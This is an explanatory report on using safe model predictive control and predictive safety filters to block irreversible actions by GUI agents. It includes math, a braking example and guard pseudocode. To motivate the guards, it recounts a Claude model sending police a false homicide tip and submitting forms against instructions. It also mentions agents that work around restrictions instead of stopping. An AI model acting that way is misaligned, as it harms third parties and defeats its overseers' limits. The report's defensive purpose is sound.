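# Safe model predictive control as a guard against irreversible actions by GUI agents

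## GUI agents and actions that cannot be undone

A GUI agent is an AI system that operates software through its graphical user interface, using the same windows, buttons and text fields as a person. A user gives it an instruction in ordinary language, such as a request to book a train or tidy a mailbox, and the agent carries it out by reading the screen and issuing taps, clicks and keystrokes. These agents run on phones, in browsers and on desktop computers, where researchers often call them computer-using agents. Most of their mistakes are easy to undo. If a wrong tap opens a menu, the next tap can close it. Some mistakes are permanent, however, and a safeguard has to stop these before they happen. One possible safeguard is safe model predictive control, which engineers developed for machines that must stay within a safe operating range. It allows an action only if a model predicts that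 the system can stay within safe limits afterwards.

### The loop and its permanent steps

The agent works in a loop. At each step it receives the current state of the interface as either a screenshot or an accessibility tree, a structured list of on-screen elements that operating systems provide mainly for the screen readers that blind people use. A model, usually one that handles both images and text, uses this observation and the user's instruction to choose one action. The device carries it out, and the resulting screen becomes the input for the next step. Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), whose *SeerGuard* is a safety system for phone agents, name five gestures that can carry risk: clicking, long-pressing, entering text, swiping and pressing enter.

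A phone agent does everything through a small set of gestures. Opening a photo and paying the rent can each take the same tap at different coordinates, so it is almost impossible to judge how serious an action is from the gesture alone. The agent also sees only the screen, not the bank's ledger, the files on a server or the recipient's inbox, which its actions can change permanently. Yu and colleagues contrast agents in a sandbox (a sealed test environment) with agents on a live phone, where a single wrong tap can buy something, leak private data, delete files or misconfigure the system.

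Deleting a file usually just moves it to a trash folder, and anybody can move it back. Emptying the folder removes the file, and no button in the app can then restore it. If a backup exists elsewhere, the loss is only an inconvenience, but the screen rarely shows whether one does.

A GUI agent may be unable to undo an action even when the action destroys nothing, as with a bank transfer. Every field remains editable until the user confirms the transfer. Afterwards the money is in another person's account, and getting it back depends on the recipient or the bank, neither of which the agent controls.

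A form sent to an outside body, such as a court or an insurer, is an even stranger case because it changes what other people know or believe. The sender can follow up with a correction but can't make the recipient forget the original.

An action is irreversible when no later action available to the agent or the user can restore what it changed with acceptable effort or expense. How much is acceptable is an open question, and it matters when a guard has to sort outcomes into classes. In all of these cases, the permanent step comes after a series of harmless ones, such as browsing the folder, typing the amount or filling in the fields. A safeguard therefore has to be right at only a few points in a task, but it can't identify those points from the gesture alone.

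### The false tip

On 9 October 2026 the AI company Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, a report on actions by its Claude models that the company did not intend. The report sorts these actions into four categories. Three involve getting past technical barriers, such as using a software flaw to run commands on a server. In the remaining category, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.

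ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) describes the best-known case. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, was assigned to generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages. One was a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, with a form for tips. At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July, the model submitted a tip saying that it might have information and recalled "seeing someone matching the description" on the street named on the page. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that there was no description to match and that the model left the name and contact fields empty.

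Anthropic's instructions to the model, quoted by ABC News, prohibited logins, new accounts, purchases, entering anyone's personal details and sending anything destructive. They listed kinds of action, and the list did not include form submissions in general, so it did not cover what the model did. A rule about outcomes, such as a rule that no text from a test may reach an outside organisation, would have covered this case. Applying it would have required predicting what the submit button does, which would have been easy here.

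The harm was small because the tip landed in spam and never reached homicide investigators. ABC News reports that officials did not explain why. The last barrier was therefore on the receiving side, outside the control of the company running the agent. Bot Mutiny quotes Anthropic's interpretation that the model was only producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone, which seems plausible given the task. The case is useful for thinking about guards because it involved no attacker or malicious user, only an odd assignment in which the next step looked reasonable. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) also mentions a separate incident in which a Claude model submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping before submission.

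Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring works. This removes the danger during tests, but an agent that books train tickets needs live access to do its job. The company has also built tooling that it says blocked all of the described cases when tested against them. Blocking known cases is an easy test, though, and the false tip was a problem because nobody had anticipated it.

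### Three moments to intervene

A safeguard can act on the instruction, on the proposed action, or after execution.

Screening the instruction adds little overhead because it happens once, before the agent acts. Yu and colleagues give "Factory reset my phone" as an instruction that screening should block and "Share the first image in the album" as one that it should allow. The second may still cause harm, depending on what the image shows and who receives it, and neither is known until the agent has opened the album. Similarly, nothing in the Philadelphia assignment, a request to perform example tasks on random webpages, suggested that it would involve a murder inquiry.

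Checks after execution have much better information because the result is visible. They may well be enough for reversible actions, since the agent can go back if the new screen is wrong. After an irreversible action, they can only reveal the mistake. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police on 7 October. The police department called the delay "unacceptable", with good reason. A faster review would have brought a quicker apology and perhaps prevented the next case, but even a review on the morning of 19 July would not have unsent the tip.

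A guard is a component that checks each action a GUI agent proposes before it is executed, when the exact click and screen are known. It can block the action or replace it with another. The check runs at every step, though most actions don't need it. Yu and colleagues report that OS-Sentinel, an earlier safety system that reviews each step with a vision-language model, is often too slow for practical use. A cautious guard can also block harmless actions, and in the extreme it could achieve perfect safety by refusing everything, which would leave the agent unable to complete any task.

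### Judging the action or judging its outcome

Guards at this point differ in what they judge. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *SAFEPRED*, call a guard reactive when it assesses safety from the current state and the proposed action alone. Does this click look safe now? A predictive guard first works out what state the click will lead to and then assesses that. (Yu and colleagues apply "reactive" mainly to checks that run after execution, so the two papers' complaints about reactive safeguards have partly different targets.)

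Chen and colleagues illustrate the difference with a practical case in which an agent has to set up Python, the programming language, for a software project. The tidy way is to create a virtual environment, a separate folder with its own copy of Python, but the project's requirements do not explicitly call for one. An agent with limited reasoning ability may then change the computer's own Python version to get the code running. A reactive guard would probably allow this, since it looks like a harmless upgrade and fixes the immediate problem. But package managers and critical services depend on the system's Python version, and the change breaks them. Recovery can mean reinstalling the system. That restores the machine, but it takes too much effort to count as simply undoing the change, so the definition of irreversibility has to include the effort of recovery.

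This case is harder than the false tip because the damage appears later, when some other program starts and fails. Right after the upgrade, the screen shows a new version number and a project that runs, so a guard that predicted only the next screen would approve the upgrade, just as a reactive one would. To catch delayed harm, the guard's horizon, the number of future steps it checks, must be long enough to include the failure. Chen and colleagues give another example of delayed harm, in which an agent cleans up log files and leaves a later audit with nothing to trace.

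The two sorts of guard are not sharply distinct. An experienced system administrator would veto the Python upgrade without simulating it, and a classifier trained on enough examples of broken machines might learn to do the same. With an explicit prediction, however, someone can later compare what was predicted with what happened. A guard that predicts outcomes might also catch a harmful action that resembles none of the known ones, but it can fail in a new way because its prediction may be wrong.

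A guard can wrongly predict what an action will do, or it can predict correctly and still make the wrong decision about whether to forbid it. In one of the synthetic training examples that Yu and colleagues describe, the task is to open the Amazon app and buy a white T-shirt. The proposed action is a click on the checkout button, the predicted outcome is the payment page, and the label is "unsafe", on the ground that the click amounts to unauthorised spending. The prediction is surely right, but the label is odd, because the user asked for the shirt and a payment page normally still allows the user to go back.

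### Prediction and control

A world model makes the predictions. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a world model as learning how an environment changes, so that it can predict the next state from the current state and an action. An agent, by contrast, chooses actions to complete a task. In computer vision, "world model" often means a system that generates plausible video. For a GUI agent, the state is a screen, the action is a tap or some typing, and the prediction may be an image or a written description of the next screen. Chu and colleagues also distinguish models that predict a single step from those that chain steps into longer simulations while following the rules of the domain. In software, those rules are the program's own logic, which a learned model has to infer from examples. Chen and colleagues use a large language model as the world model because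 they think its training has already taught it roughly how websites and devices respond.

Model predictive control, or MPC, is a way of acting on such predictions. Engineers developed it in the 1970s for refineries and chemical plants. The controller plans a sequence of moves over a finite number of future steps, applies only the first, observes the result, and plans again. This works even with a mediocre model, because each new observation corrects the last prediction before the errors pile up. Safe MPC adds limits that the system must never cross. One variant, the predictive safety filter, checks actions chosen by somebody else and allows them as long as the system can still stay within its limits afterwards. But replanning doesn't help if the first move can't be undone, such as emptying the trash.

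Whether this kind of check can guard a GUI agent against irreversible actions depends largely on whether anyone can predict their outcomes. Engineers can write down the mechanics that govern a car, but a GUI agent usually cannot read an app's code or see the servers it runs on, and the outcome also depends on other people. However, a guard may not need to predict everything. No model could have foreseen that the Philadelphia tip would end up in spam, but to block it, a guard only needed to predict that a made-up statement would be sent to an outside recipient.

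The answer also depends on whether a rejected action leaves a safe alternative. The car can brake, and an agent can often just stop. Stopping usually does no harm, although abandoning a task halfway through moving a set of files may leave them in a worse state than finishing or never starting. The agent also has to respect the rejection. Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour in its report to what it calls persistence, in which Claude, as Fortune quotes the company, "works around a restriction instead of stopping". Chen and colleagues similarly warn that an agent may keep proposing the same dangerous action if the guard rejects it without any guidance on what to do instead. SeerGuard avoids the problem by ending the task at the first action it labels unsafe, which leaves the T-shirt purchase unfinished.

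## How safe model predictive control approves an action

A controller for a physical machine can rarely just end the task as SeerGuard does, since a moving car, for example, would keep moving. It needs a safe alternative before it rejects an action. The predictive safety filter plans one in advance, passing an action only after finding a route from the action's outcome to a state that is safe indefinitely. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, designed the filter for reinforcement learning, where a program learns a task by trial and error and tries dangerous inputs along the way. The filter doesn't need information about how the program chooses its inputs, so it would work just as well with a human driver.

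### The planning problem

The method describes a machine by its state x, a list of numbers such as position and speed. The controller chooses an input u, such as an acceleration. A model f predicts the next state x′ from the current state and the input: x′ = f(x, u). The safety set X contains every permissible state, and U contains every input that the machine can physically carry out.

At each step the learning program proposes an input, u_L. The filter then searches for a sequence of N inputs, u₀ to u_{N−1}, that makes the distance ‖u_L − u₀‖ as small as possible under these conditions:

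- The plan starts from the measured current state, x₀.
- Each further state follows from the model: x_{i+1} = f(x_i, u_i).
- Every state lies in X and every input lies in U.
- Every pair (x_i, u_i) lies in a region where the model is accurate.
- The last state, x_N, lies in the terminal safe set S.

Only the first input, u₀, counts towards the distance. If the distance is zero, the proposal begins a safe plan and the filter passes it unchanged. Otherwise the filter applies u₀, the closest input to the proposal that begins a safe plan. The remaining inputs form the backup plan. In normal operation the machine rarely carries them out, because the filter replaces the backup plan at the next step.

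The terminal safe set consists of states from which a known simple policy keeps the system in the safety set forever. It can be quite small. Wabersich and Zeilinger tested the filter on a simulated pendulum that has to swing from hanging to upright. Their terminal safe set contained the states in which the pendulum hangs within 30 degrees of straight down and turns no faster than 30 degrees per second. The simple policy there is to apply no torque.

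### A braking example

Suppose a vehicle drives towards a wall, and its position p may not exceed 10. At each step, its position changes by its speed v, so p′ = p + v, and its speed changes by the input u, so v′ = v + u, where u is −1 (brake), 0 (coast) or +1 (accelerate). The vehicle starts at p = 0 with v = 3. The table shows what happens if it accelerates or coasts once and then keeps braking, with each state written as (p, v).

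| Step | Accelerate, then brake | Coast, then brake |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 3) | (0, 3) |
| 1 | (3, 4) | (3, 3) |
| 2 | (7, 3) | (6, 2) |
| 3 | (10, 2) | (8, 1) |
| 4 | (12, 1) | (9, 0) |

A check that tests only whether p stays at or below 10 for the next three steps accepts the acceleration. At step 3 the vehicle is at the limit and still moving at speed 2, so the next step takes it to 12 whatever the input. The crash was already unavoidable at step 1, when the vehicle was still 7 units from the wall.

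We can add a terminal condition that requires the plan to end with the vehicle at rest and p no greater than 10. Once the vehicle is at rest, the simple policy is to keep u = 0. With a four-step horizon, no valid plan starts with acceleration, but one starts with coasting and ends at (9, 0). So if the program proposes +1, the filter applies 0 instead.

The horizon still matters when there is a terminal condition. With only three steps, the filter would reject coasting as well, since the vehicle would still be moving at the end of the plan. Only immediate braking, through (3, 2) and (5, 1) to (6, 0), brings it to rest in time. A horizon that is too short therefore causes false alarms when there is a terminal condition, instead of the misses it causes without one. For actions that nobody can undo, false alarms are usually less harmful than misses. The terminal condition also helps with delayed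 harm, as with the Python upgrade, because the plan does not have to extend as far as the failure if it ends in a state from which no failure can follow, though somebody still has to show that such states exist.

In this example, a formula could replace the planning. Full braking from (p, v) brings the vehicle to rest at p + v(v + 1)/2, so a state with forward speed v is recoverable exactly when this stopping position is at most 10. The stopping position is 13 for (3, 4) and 9 for (3, 3). A function that gives the remaining margin for every state is a simple safety value function. For most systems, nobody can write down such a function. *Predictive control barrier functions* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) puts the practical limit for computing safe sets in advance at three or four state dimensions, unless engineers accept crude approximations. Planning from the current state avoids having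 to classify every other state.

### Reusing the previous plan

After coasting, the vehicle is at (3, 3). Accelerating or coasting again would make the crash unavoidable, so the filter allows only braking, which is also the next input in the stored backup plan. At (8, 1) the filter can allow coasting again, because the vehicle would move to (9, 1) and could still stop at 10.

Sometimes the search for a new full-length plan fails even though the system is in no danger. This can happen because the terminal policy only has to keep the system inside X. It does not have to keep the system inside S, so a state may be one step away from S and yet have no plan that ends in S exactly N steps from now. Wabersich and Zeilinger's algorithm deals with this in three branches:

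1. Solve the problem with the full horizon N. If a plan exists, apply its first input and note the time.
2. If no plan exists, shorten the horizon by the number of steps since the last success and solve again.
3. If N steps have passed since the last success, hand control to the terminal policy.

When the model is exact, the system is where the old plan predicted, so the unused part of that plan still leads to S and the shortened problem always has a solution. When the unused part runs out, the system is in S and the terminal policy applies. A theorem in *Safety-Aware Dimension Selection for Reduced-Order Model Predictive Control* (2026) shows that a stored plan can serve as a backup for up to N consecutive steps, after which the terminal controller continues. The system can therefore tolerate a brief solver crash.

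### Why a safe plan continues to exist

Recursive feasibility means that if a safe plan exists now, one will also exist at the next step. This has a short proof if the model is exact wherever the filter plans and the terminal safe set is invariant, meaning that the terminal policy never leads out of it.

Let u₀, …, u_{N−1} be a valid plan with states x₀, …, x_N, where x_N lies in S. The filter applies u₀, and the system moves to x₁. The next plan can consist of the old inputs u₁, …, u_{N−1} followed by the input that the terminal policy chooses at x_N. The old inputs lead through x₂ to x_N, and these states satisfy the limits because they belonged to a valid plan. The last input leads from x_N to another state in S, because S is invariant. The new sequence has N inputs and satisfies every condition, so it is a valid plan. The same argument works at every later step, and since each plan starts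 from a state in X, the system never leaves the safety set.

For the vehicle at (3, 3), the construction gives three steps of braking and one of standing still: (6, 2), (8, 1), (9, 0), (9, 0).

This proof does not use the proposed input. *Predictive safety filter using system level synthesis* (Leeman, Köhler and colleagues, 2022) notes that recursive feasibility is independent of the cost function and hence of the proposal. A program that demanded full acceleration at every step would make the vehicle move jerkily, but could not make it reach the wall. This is probably the method's most attractive feature for anyone guarding an AI system whose reasoning they cannot inspect. However, the proof requires a valid initial plan, so it does not guarantee safety for a vehicle that starts at (3, 4).

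The first version of the scheme, for linear systems, already contained both variants. In *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control*, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018) prove that the stored plan is unnecessary if the terminal set is invariant but required if the set is more general. They also show how the terminal set can grow during operation, so a guard of this kind can start out very cautious and become less so. When the planning problem is convex (roughly, when any blend of two valid plans is also valid), states with successful plans can be added to the set, along with all the states between them. In their simulation of a mass on a spring, the enlarged set covered a significant part of the state space after 115 steps.

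### Planning with an imperfect model

With an imperfect model, the system does not land exactly on x₁, so the proof fails at its second sentence. The filter can allow for the error by shrinking the safety set when it plans, which is called constraint tightening. Suppose the vehicle may travel up to 0.3 farther than predicted in each step in which it moves. The plan to coast and then brake has four such steps, so the vehicle could end at 10.2 instead of 9. To prevent this, the filter plans with stricter limits of 9.7, 9.4, 9.1 and 8.8 for the four steps. The predicted end at 9 exceeds the last limit, so the filter brakes at once.

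A controller that corrects the error along the way can keep it bounded. In the linear scheme, Wabersich and Zeilinger add a correction to each planned input, proportional to the gap between the actual state and the predicted one. They then compute a set that the gap, once inside, can never leave under this correction. Placing this set around each point of the predicted path gives a tube that contains the actual path. The planner keeps the whole tube inside X and requires it to end inside the terminal safe set. For the mass on a spring, where the model's parameters were off by 20 per cent, they estimated the tube from 600 measurements and put the probability that it contains the actual path at 0.97.

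A correction rule chosen in advance makes the filter more cautious than necessary. Leeman and colleagues let the planner optimise the correction together with the path. On a simulated system much like the vehicle above, this approach certified almost the largest set of states that any method could and changed the proposed inputs less severely, but it required more computation at every step.

For nonlinear systems, Wabersich and Zeilinger use a tube that widens with each predicted step. With each limit scaled so that its maximum is 1, the maximum for step i of the plan becomes 1 − ε_i, where

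ε_i = ε · (1 − (√ρ)^i) / (1 − √ρ).

Here ε is the margin left for one step's error, and ρ, a number between 0 and 1, describes how quickly a correcting controller can return the system to a planned path. Each step multiplies the system's distance from that path by about √ρ, so a smaller ρ means faster correction.

The formula is exactly what the proof of recursive feasibility needs. After one step, the actual state differs slightly from the prediction. A new plan can be constructed by following the old one with the correcting controller switched on. By step i of the new plan, the remaining gap uses up at most ε(√ρ)^i of the limit. The old plan stayed within 1 − ε_{i+1} at that moment. Adding the two gives 1 − ε_{i+1} + ε(√ρ)^i, which equals 1 − ε_i, the limit for the new plan. A valid plan one step shorter therefore exists. The correcting controller serves only to prove that a solution exists,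 and the filter never has to run it.

A longer horizon gives the planner more time to reach a safe state but leaves fewer permissible states at the end of the plan. In the pendulum test, ε was 0.02, ρ was 0.99 and the horizon was 20 steps of 0.05 seconds. With these values, the formula reduces each limit by about 38 per cent by the last step, and at 58 steps it would leave no permissible state.

### Safety at a chosen probability

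When engineers learn a model from data, they usually cannot be certain of any bound on its error. Wabersich and Zeilinger therefore call a system safe if it satisfies all limits at all future times with at least a probability p that the designer chooses. This is much stronger than requiring each step to be safe with probability p. If each step were safe with probability 0.999, independently of the others, a run of 1,000 steps would be safe only about 37 per cent of the time.

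The safety guarantee can cover all time because the system is assumed to be deterministic, with only its parameters unknown. The data give a region that contains the true parameters with probability p. If the parameters are in that region, the error bound holds at every step, and the rest of the proof involves no chance. If they are outside it, there is no guarantee. The probability p therefore applies once to the whole run, not separately to each step. The argument does not cover systems with new randomness at every step, such as gusts of wind of unlimited strength.

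The theorem also requires a terminal safe set, a valid plan at the start, and a correcting controller that works near every planned path. The map of possible model errors must change continuously with the state and input, so that a slight change in the plan does not cause a jump in the possible errors. The admissible error must also be small enough for the chosen tightening. The theorem establishes that a small enough error exists for every ε. To find it in practice, Wabersich and Zeilinger suggest lowering the admissible error until all simulated runs stay within the limits.

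Their pendulum had to stay between −60 and 185 degrees, so it could overshoot the upright position, at 180 degrees, by only 5 degrees. The initial data covered only the area around the bottom. After eight attempts, or about 30 seconds, the learning program swung the pendulum up without breaking a limit, and the filter intervened less often as the model improved. Without the filter, the same program broke the limits. The result is encouraging, but the demonstration meets the theorem's conditions only approximately, because the model used polynomials up to the fifth power. Gravity's effect on a pendulum depends on the sine of its angle, which no such polynomial matches exactly. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, a survey by Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), warns that this type of model becomes overconfident when the functions it is built from are wrong.

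Schoellig and colleagues also note that Gaussian processes, which attach an uncertainty to each prediction, can give probabilistic guarantees that the system stays within its limits. They add that neural networks can come with error bounds if engineers restrict how sharply the networks' outputs may change. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (2026) requires the terminal controller in such filters to keep the model's predictive uncertainty below a fixed cap, as well as keeping the system in a safe region. This would rule out a resting state that is absent from the model's training data.

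### Model predictive shielding

The predictive safety filter solves an optimisation problem at every step, which can be slow for complicated systems. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) replaces this optimisation with a simulation of one fixed backup policy. The shield simulates the proposed action followed by the backup policy. If the simulated system reaches an invariant set within N steps without leaving the safety set, the shield accepts the action. Otherwise, it applies the backup policy instead.

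The proof is again by induction. A state is recoverable if the backup policy can safely bring the system from it to the invariant set. From a recoverable state, the shield either takes an action that leads to another recoverable state or follows the backup policy, which also leads to one.

For the vehicle, the natural backup policy is to brake until it stops. The shield then accepts and rejects the same actions as the filter with a long enough horizon, but it responds differently after a rejection. When the proposed action at (0, 3) is to accelerate, the filter coasts because coasting is the nearest safe input, while the shield brakes.

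Bastani tested the shield on a simulated cart that has to move while balancing a pole. The learned policy had trained on runs of 200 steps and was perfectly safe on them, but on runs of 1,000 steps its safety fell to almost zero. The shielded version stayed at 100 per cent. He also tried a shield that could hold the pole steady but had no policy for getting back to a steady state. It was just as safe, but the cart barely moved. Much of a guard's usefulness seems to depend on how many situations its backup policy can recover from.

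Relying on one backup policy also causes false alarms. A car entering a bend may fail the test because braking in a straight line would take it off the road, even though steering round the bend would be safe. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares the shield with gatekeeper, which tries several moments for switching to the backup policy. Gatekeeper could let the car finish the bend and brake afterwards. The paper proves that gatekeeper lets the original controller act in every state where the shield does, and possibly in more.

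Bastani's proof assumes an exact model. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (Li and Bastani, 2019) extends the shield to random disturbances. The method simulates the backup policy many times and fits a box around the simulated states at each step. The boxes form a tube, and the shield tightens the limits by the size of the boxes. In simulations with a cart and two kinds of moving particle, the shield kept every run safe, but the chance of reaching the goal fell by about 20 per cent in the hardest setting.

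The formal guarantee is far weaker than these results, which therefore owe more to a cautious backup controller than to the proof. The guarantee covers one step at a time, and Li and Bastani acknowledge that it does not extend to an infinite run, because a large disturbance can occur at any step. They also used only 1,500 simulations. By their own formula, that many samples of a four-number state certify a box that misses roughly 15 per cent of outcomes, and reducing this to 1 per cent would take more than 600,000 samples. Conformal thresholds, which come from held-out data, are another way to bound such errors.

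### Recovery from outside the safe region

An unexpected push can leave the system in a state from which no safe plan exists, so the filter returns no input. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) add a recovery mechanism that softens the limits. A plan may exceed the limit at step i by an amount called slack. The planner first finds the plan with the least total slack, then keeps those slack amounts fixed and chooses the input closest to the proposal. If a plan without slack exists, the mechanism doesn't change the filter's choice.

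Softening alone may not bring the system back. A violation predicted three steps ahead can become an equal violation two steps ahead. Wabersich and Zeilinger therefore make the limits slightly stricter for each later step of the plan. As a predicted state comes closer to the present, its limit relaxes and the slack shrinks. For plans that cannot reach the terminal safe set in time, they use a control barrier function, which measures how far a state is from that set and which some available input can always reduce. They prove that, with enough weight on this term, the system returns towards the region where safe plans exist if it starts within a certain distance of that region.

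This works well for limits that a system can exceed for a while, such as a temperature. From (3, 4), the recovery plan would have the vehicle pass 10, stop at about 13 and reverse. If there were a wall at 10, the vehicle would hit it. An irreversible action is like hitting the wall, because it can't be undone afterward, so a guard against such actions has to rely on the hard limits.

### What the guarantee assumes

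1. The filter receives the full current state. Wabersich and Zeilinger assume this for the linear scheme, and Bastani assumes perception good enough to locate every obstacle.
2. The model's error has a known bound wherever the filter plans. Even a small error beyond that bound can leave the planner without a solution.
3. Somebody has written down the safety set, normally as inequalities on the state. The filter enforces only these. A vehicle with the single limit p ≤ 10 will stop before the wall and drive through anything that stands at 5.
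4. A terminal safe set exists, and the system can reach it within the horizon. Bastani argues that most robots have suitable resting states, such as standing upright, hovering or treading water.
5. The system can carry out the backup plan. A plan that counts on braking at −1 is worthless if worn brakes manage only −0.5.
6. The check finishes before the system needs its next input. On a laptop, Leeman and colleagues measured 4.8 milliseconds for the standard linear filter, 65.7 for their less cautious version and 0.031 for one that does nearly all its computing in advance. Even with a fast check, repetition adds up: in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026), checking every step took up most of the training time. Bastani allows the shield to treat a check that runs out of time as a rejection, which is safe as long as the backup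 policy is ready to take over.

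## The same check rewritten for an app

Wabersich and Zeilinger's filter works on numbers such as angles and speeds, whereas an app gives the agent only a picture and a choice of taps. Every part of the planning problem still has a counterpart in software. The mapping, the proof and the worked examples below are original to this report. The closest published work is *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Baheri and Wei, 2026), which presents a filter for agents that call software tools by name instead of tapping on a screen.

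| Predictive safety filter | Guard for an app |
|---|---|
| State x, such as position and speed | Data on the device and servers, the screen, the time, and a record of approvals and losses |
| Input u | One tap, swipe or text entry, or waiting |
| Model f | A prediction of what the action changes |
| Safety set X | States with no unapproved permanent loss |
| Terminal safe set S | States in which the agent can stop and nothing harmful follows |
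| Terminal policy | Do nothing |
| Closest safe input | Another candidate, or a new proposal from the agent |

### What the state has to contain

The state has to contain everything that determines what the next action will do. For the vehicle in the braking example, position and speed were enough. An app's state has to include more than what is on the screen, because a tap on "Pay" may charge the user's own card or an employer's, and the checkout page can look the same in both cases.

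A guard does not need all of the data, though. Baheri and Wei tested their filter on a simulated file system and reduced its state to four yes-or-no facts: whether the agent is in a protected folder, whether it can write there, whether it has confirmation, and whether it has already issued a destructive command. They then checked in the logs whether the next state still depended on earlier ones once these facts were known. They found no such dependence in any of the 15 cases with enough data. When they removed the fact about confirmation, the dependence appeared in 4 of 7 cases. They note that this kind of test can show that the chosen facts are insufficient, but cannot prove that they are sufficient.

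The available actions also depend on the state. The vehicle could brake at any speed, but an agent can tap "Cancel" only on a screen that shows the button, so a backup plan must start with the steps that lead to that screen. The agent can always wait, which leaves the app alone for one step.

Wabersich and Zeilinger's filter also confines its plans to regions where the model is accurate. A crude equivalent would be to forbid anything unfamiliar. In Baheri and Wei's test, forbidding every combination of state and action that appeared fewer than ten times in the logs ruled out 80.2 per cent of the combinations. Their own filter blocks an unseen combination only if its worst possible outcome would be harmful, and it ruled out 4.2 per cent.

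### Turning a forbidden step into a forbidden state

The filter's limits apply to states, but "no unapproved permanent loss" is a limit on changes between states. An album is fine with either 40 or 39 photos, but going from 40 to 39 without approval breaks the rule, and you can't tell from either state alone whether that happened.

The solution is to record the loss in the state. Let the variable ℓ start at 0. After each action,

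ℓ′ = 1 if ℓ = 1 already, or if the action causes a permanent loss that the user has not approved; otherwise ℓ′ = 0.

The safety set X then consists of all states with ℓ = 0. Engineers use the term "latch" for a variable that stays set, such as Baheri and Wei's fact about destructive commands. Moving a photo to the trash leaves ℓ at 0 because the photo can be restored, but emptying the trash sets ℓ to 1. If the user has agreed to lose last month's screenshots, the state also includes that approval, so deleting them leaves ℓ at 0.

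Limits on amounts need a counter instead of a latch. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) describes an assistant that may transfer only up to a set amount to any one recipient per day. The guard keeps a running total for each recipient and day, and checks whether the new transfer would push it over the cap. Without that total, an agent with a $50 limit could send the same recipient $40 ten times in a day.

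Rules about order and timing work the same way. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) use the example of a water tank whose valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. They write the rule as a small state machine that tracks recent switching and combine it with a coarse model of the tank. The result has 602 states, some of which are forbidden or lead unavoidably to a forbidden one. The shield blocks the valve from opening when the 100-litre tank holds more than 93 litres, because the valve would then have to stay open too long.

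Some rules can't be checked this way. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (2015) summarises a classic result by Fred Schneider: a monitor that can only accept an action or abort the program can enforce exactly the safety properties, which are rules whose violation happens at a definite moment and can't be repaired afterwards. Ray's counterexample is the rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. This rule is never definitely broken, since the confirmation might still come. The guard can't take a payment back, and if it blocked payments, it would also block those that somebody was about to confirm. A deadline, such as confirmation within a day, would make the rule checkable, but then an agent could break it by doing nothing.

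### When actions have no distance

When the filter rejects an acceleration of +1, it can apply 0, the nearest safe value. Taps have no similarly useful measure of distance, since "Archive" and "Delete" may be neighbouring buttons and $50 and $500 differ by one keystroke. The only distance that makes sense for every pair of actions is 0 if they are the same and 1 if they are different. With that distance, the filter still passes a safe proposal unchanged, but after a rejection every safe action is equally close, including those unrelated to the task.

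The preference has to come from the agent instead. Alshiekh and colleagues describe two ways to do this. In the first, the shield gives the agent a list of safe actions and the agent picks one. In the second, the agent ranks several actions and the shield takes the first safe one, choosing an unranked action only if all of those are unsafe. Both suit a game with a few moves better than a phone, where text entry alone allows an enormous number of actions, but ranking three or four candidates is still practical.

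The guard can also let the agent propose another action. In *OSGuard* (2026), a safety benchmark for computer-use agents, the guard returns a short explanation with each rejection, and the agent proposes a revised action from the same state. Baheri and Wei's filter stops the agent at the fourth refusal in a row. The retries helped one of their agents, a small language model with 3 billion parameters, which completed 3.3 per cent of its tasks without the filter and 38.7 per cent with it. The model tended to change permissions before obtaining confirmation, and went back to obtain it when the filter refused the change.

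Asking again takes too long for a moving car. An app usually stays as it is while the agent thinks, unless something is already in progress.

### The algorithm

The guard needs a horizon N and a maximum number of refusals K. It starts in a state from which the agent could safely stop.

```
GUARDED-RUN(N, K)
    plan ← empty
    repeat
        s ← current state, including approvals and losses
        chosen ← none
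        repeat up to K times, until chosen is set
            a ← agent's proposal in s
            if a = DONE and s is in S
                return
            if a is an action available in s
                s1 ← f(s, a)
                if s1 is in X and BACKUP(s1, N − 1) finds p
                    chosen ← a
            if chosen = none
                tell the agent the reason for the refusal
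        if chosen is set
            execute chosen
            plan ← p
        else if plan is not empty
            execute the first action of plan and remove it
        else
            return            // s is in S, so stopping is safe

BACKUP(s, n)
    if s is in S, return the empty plan
    if n = 0, return failure
    for each action b available in s
        s1 ← f(s, b)
        if s1 is in X and BACKUP(s1, n − 1) finds p
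            return b followed by p
    return failure
```

With an exact model, the guard always has a plan that leads from the current state to S. It checks for one before it executes a proposal, and after each step of a plan, the remaining steps still lead to S. An empty plan means that the state is already in S. Wabersich and Zeilinger's filter needs a special branch that shortens the horizon, because its terminal policy may leave S. Here the terminal policy is to wait, which never leads out of S because S contains exactly the states in which the agent can wait forever. A plan can therefore have any length up to N, and the guard doesn't need the extra branch.

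DONE needs its own check because declaring the task finished amounts to proposing to wait forever. A guard that shut down on DONE without checking would abandon any backup plan it still held.

With 30 available actions per screen, the search in BACKUP can take more than 800,000 predictions to look four steps ahead. A vehicle's planner can follow the slope of a smooth function towards a solution, but an app has no such slope. Checking one suggested plan, such as opening the account page and tapping "Cancel", takes only one prediction per step. Like Bastani's shield with its single backup policy, this method causes more false alarms than the full search, but a plan that passes is just as good as one the full search finds.

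### When one step is enough

For many apps, the guard needs no search at all.

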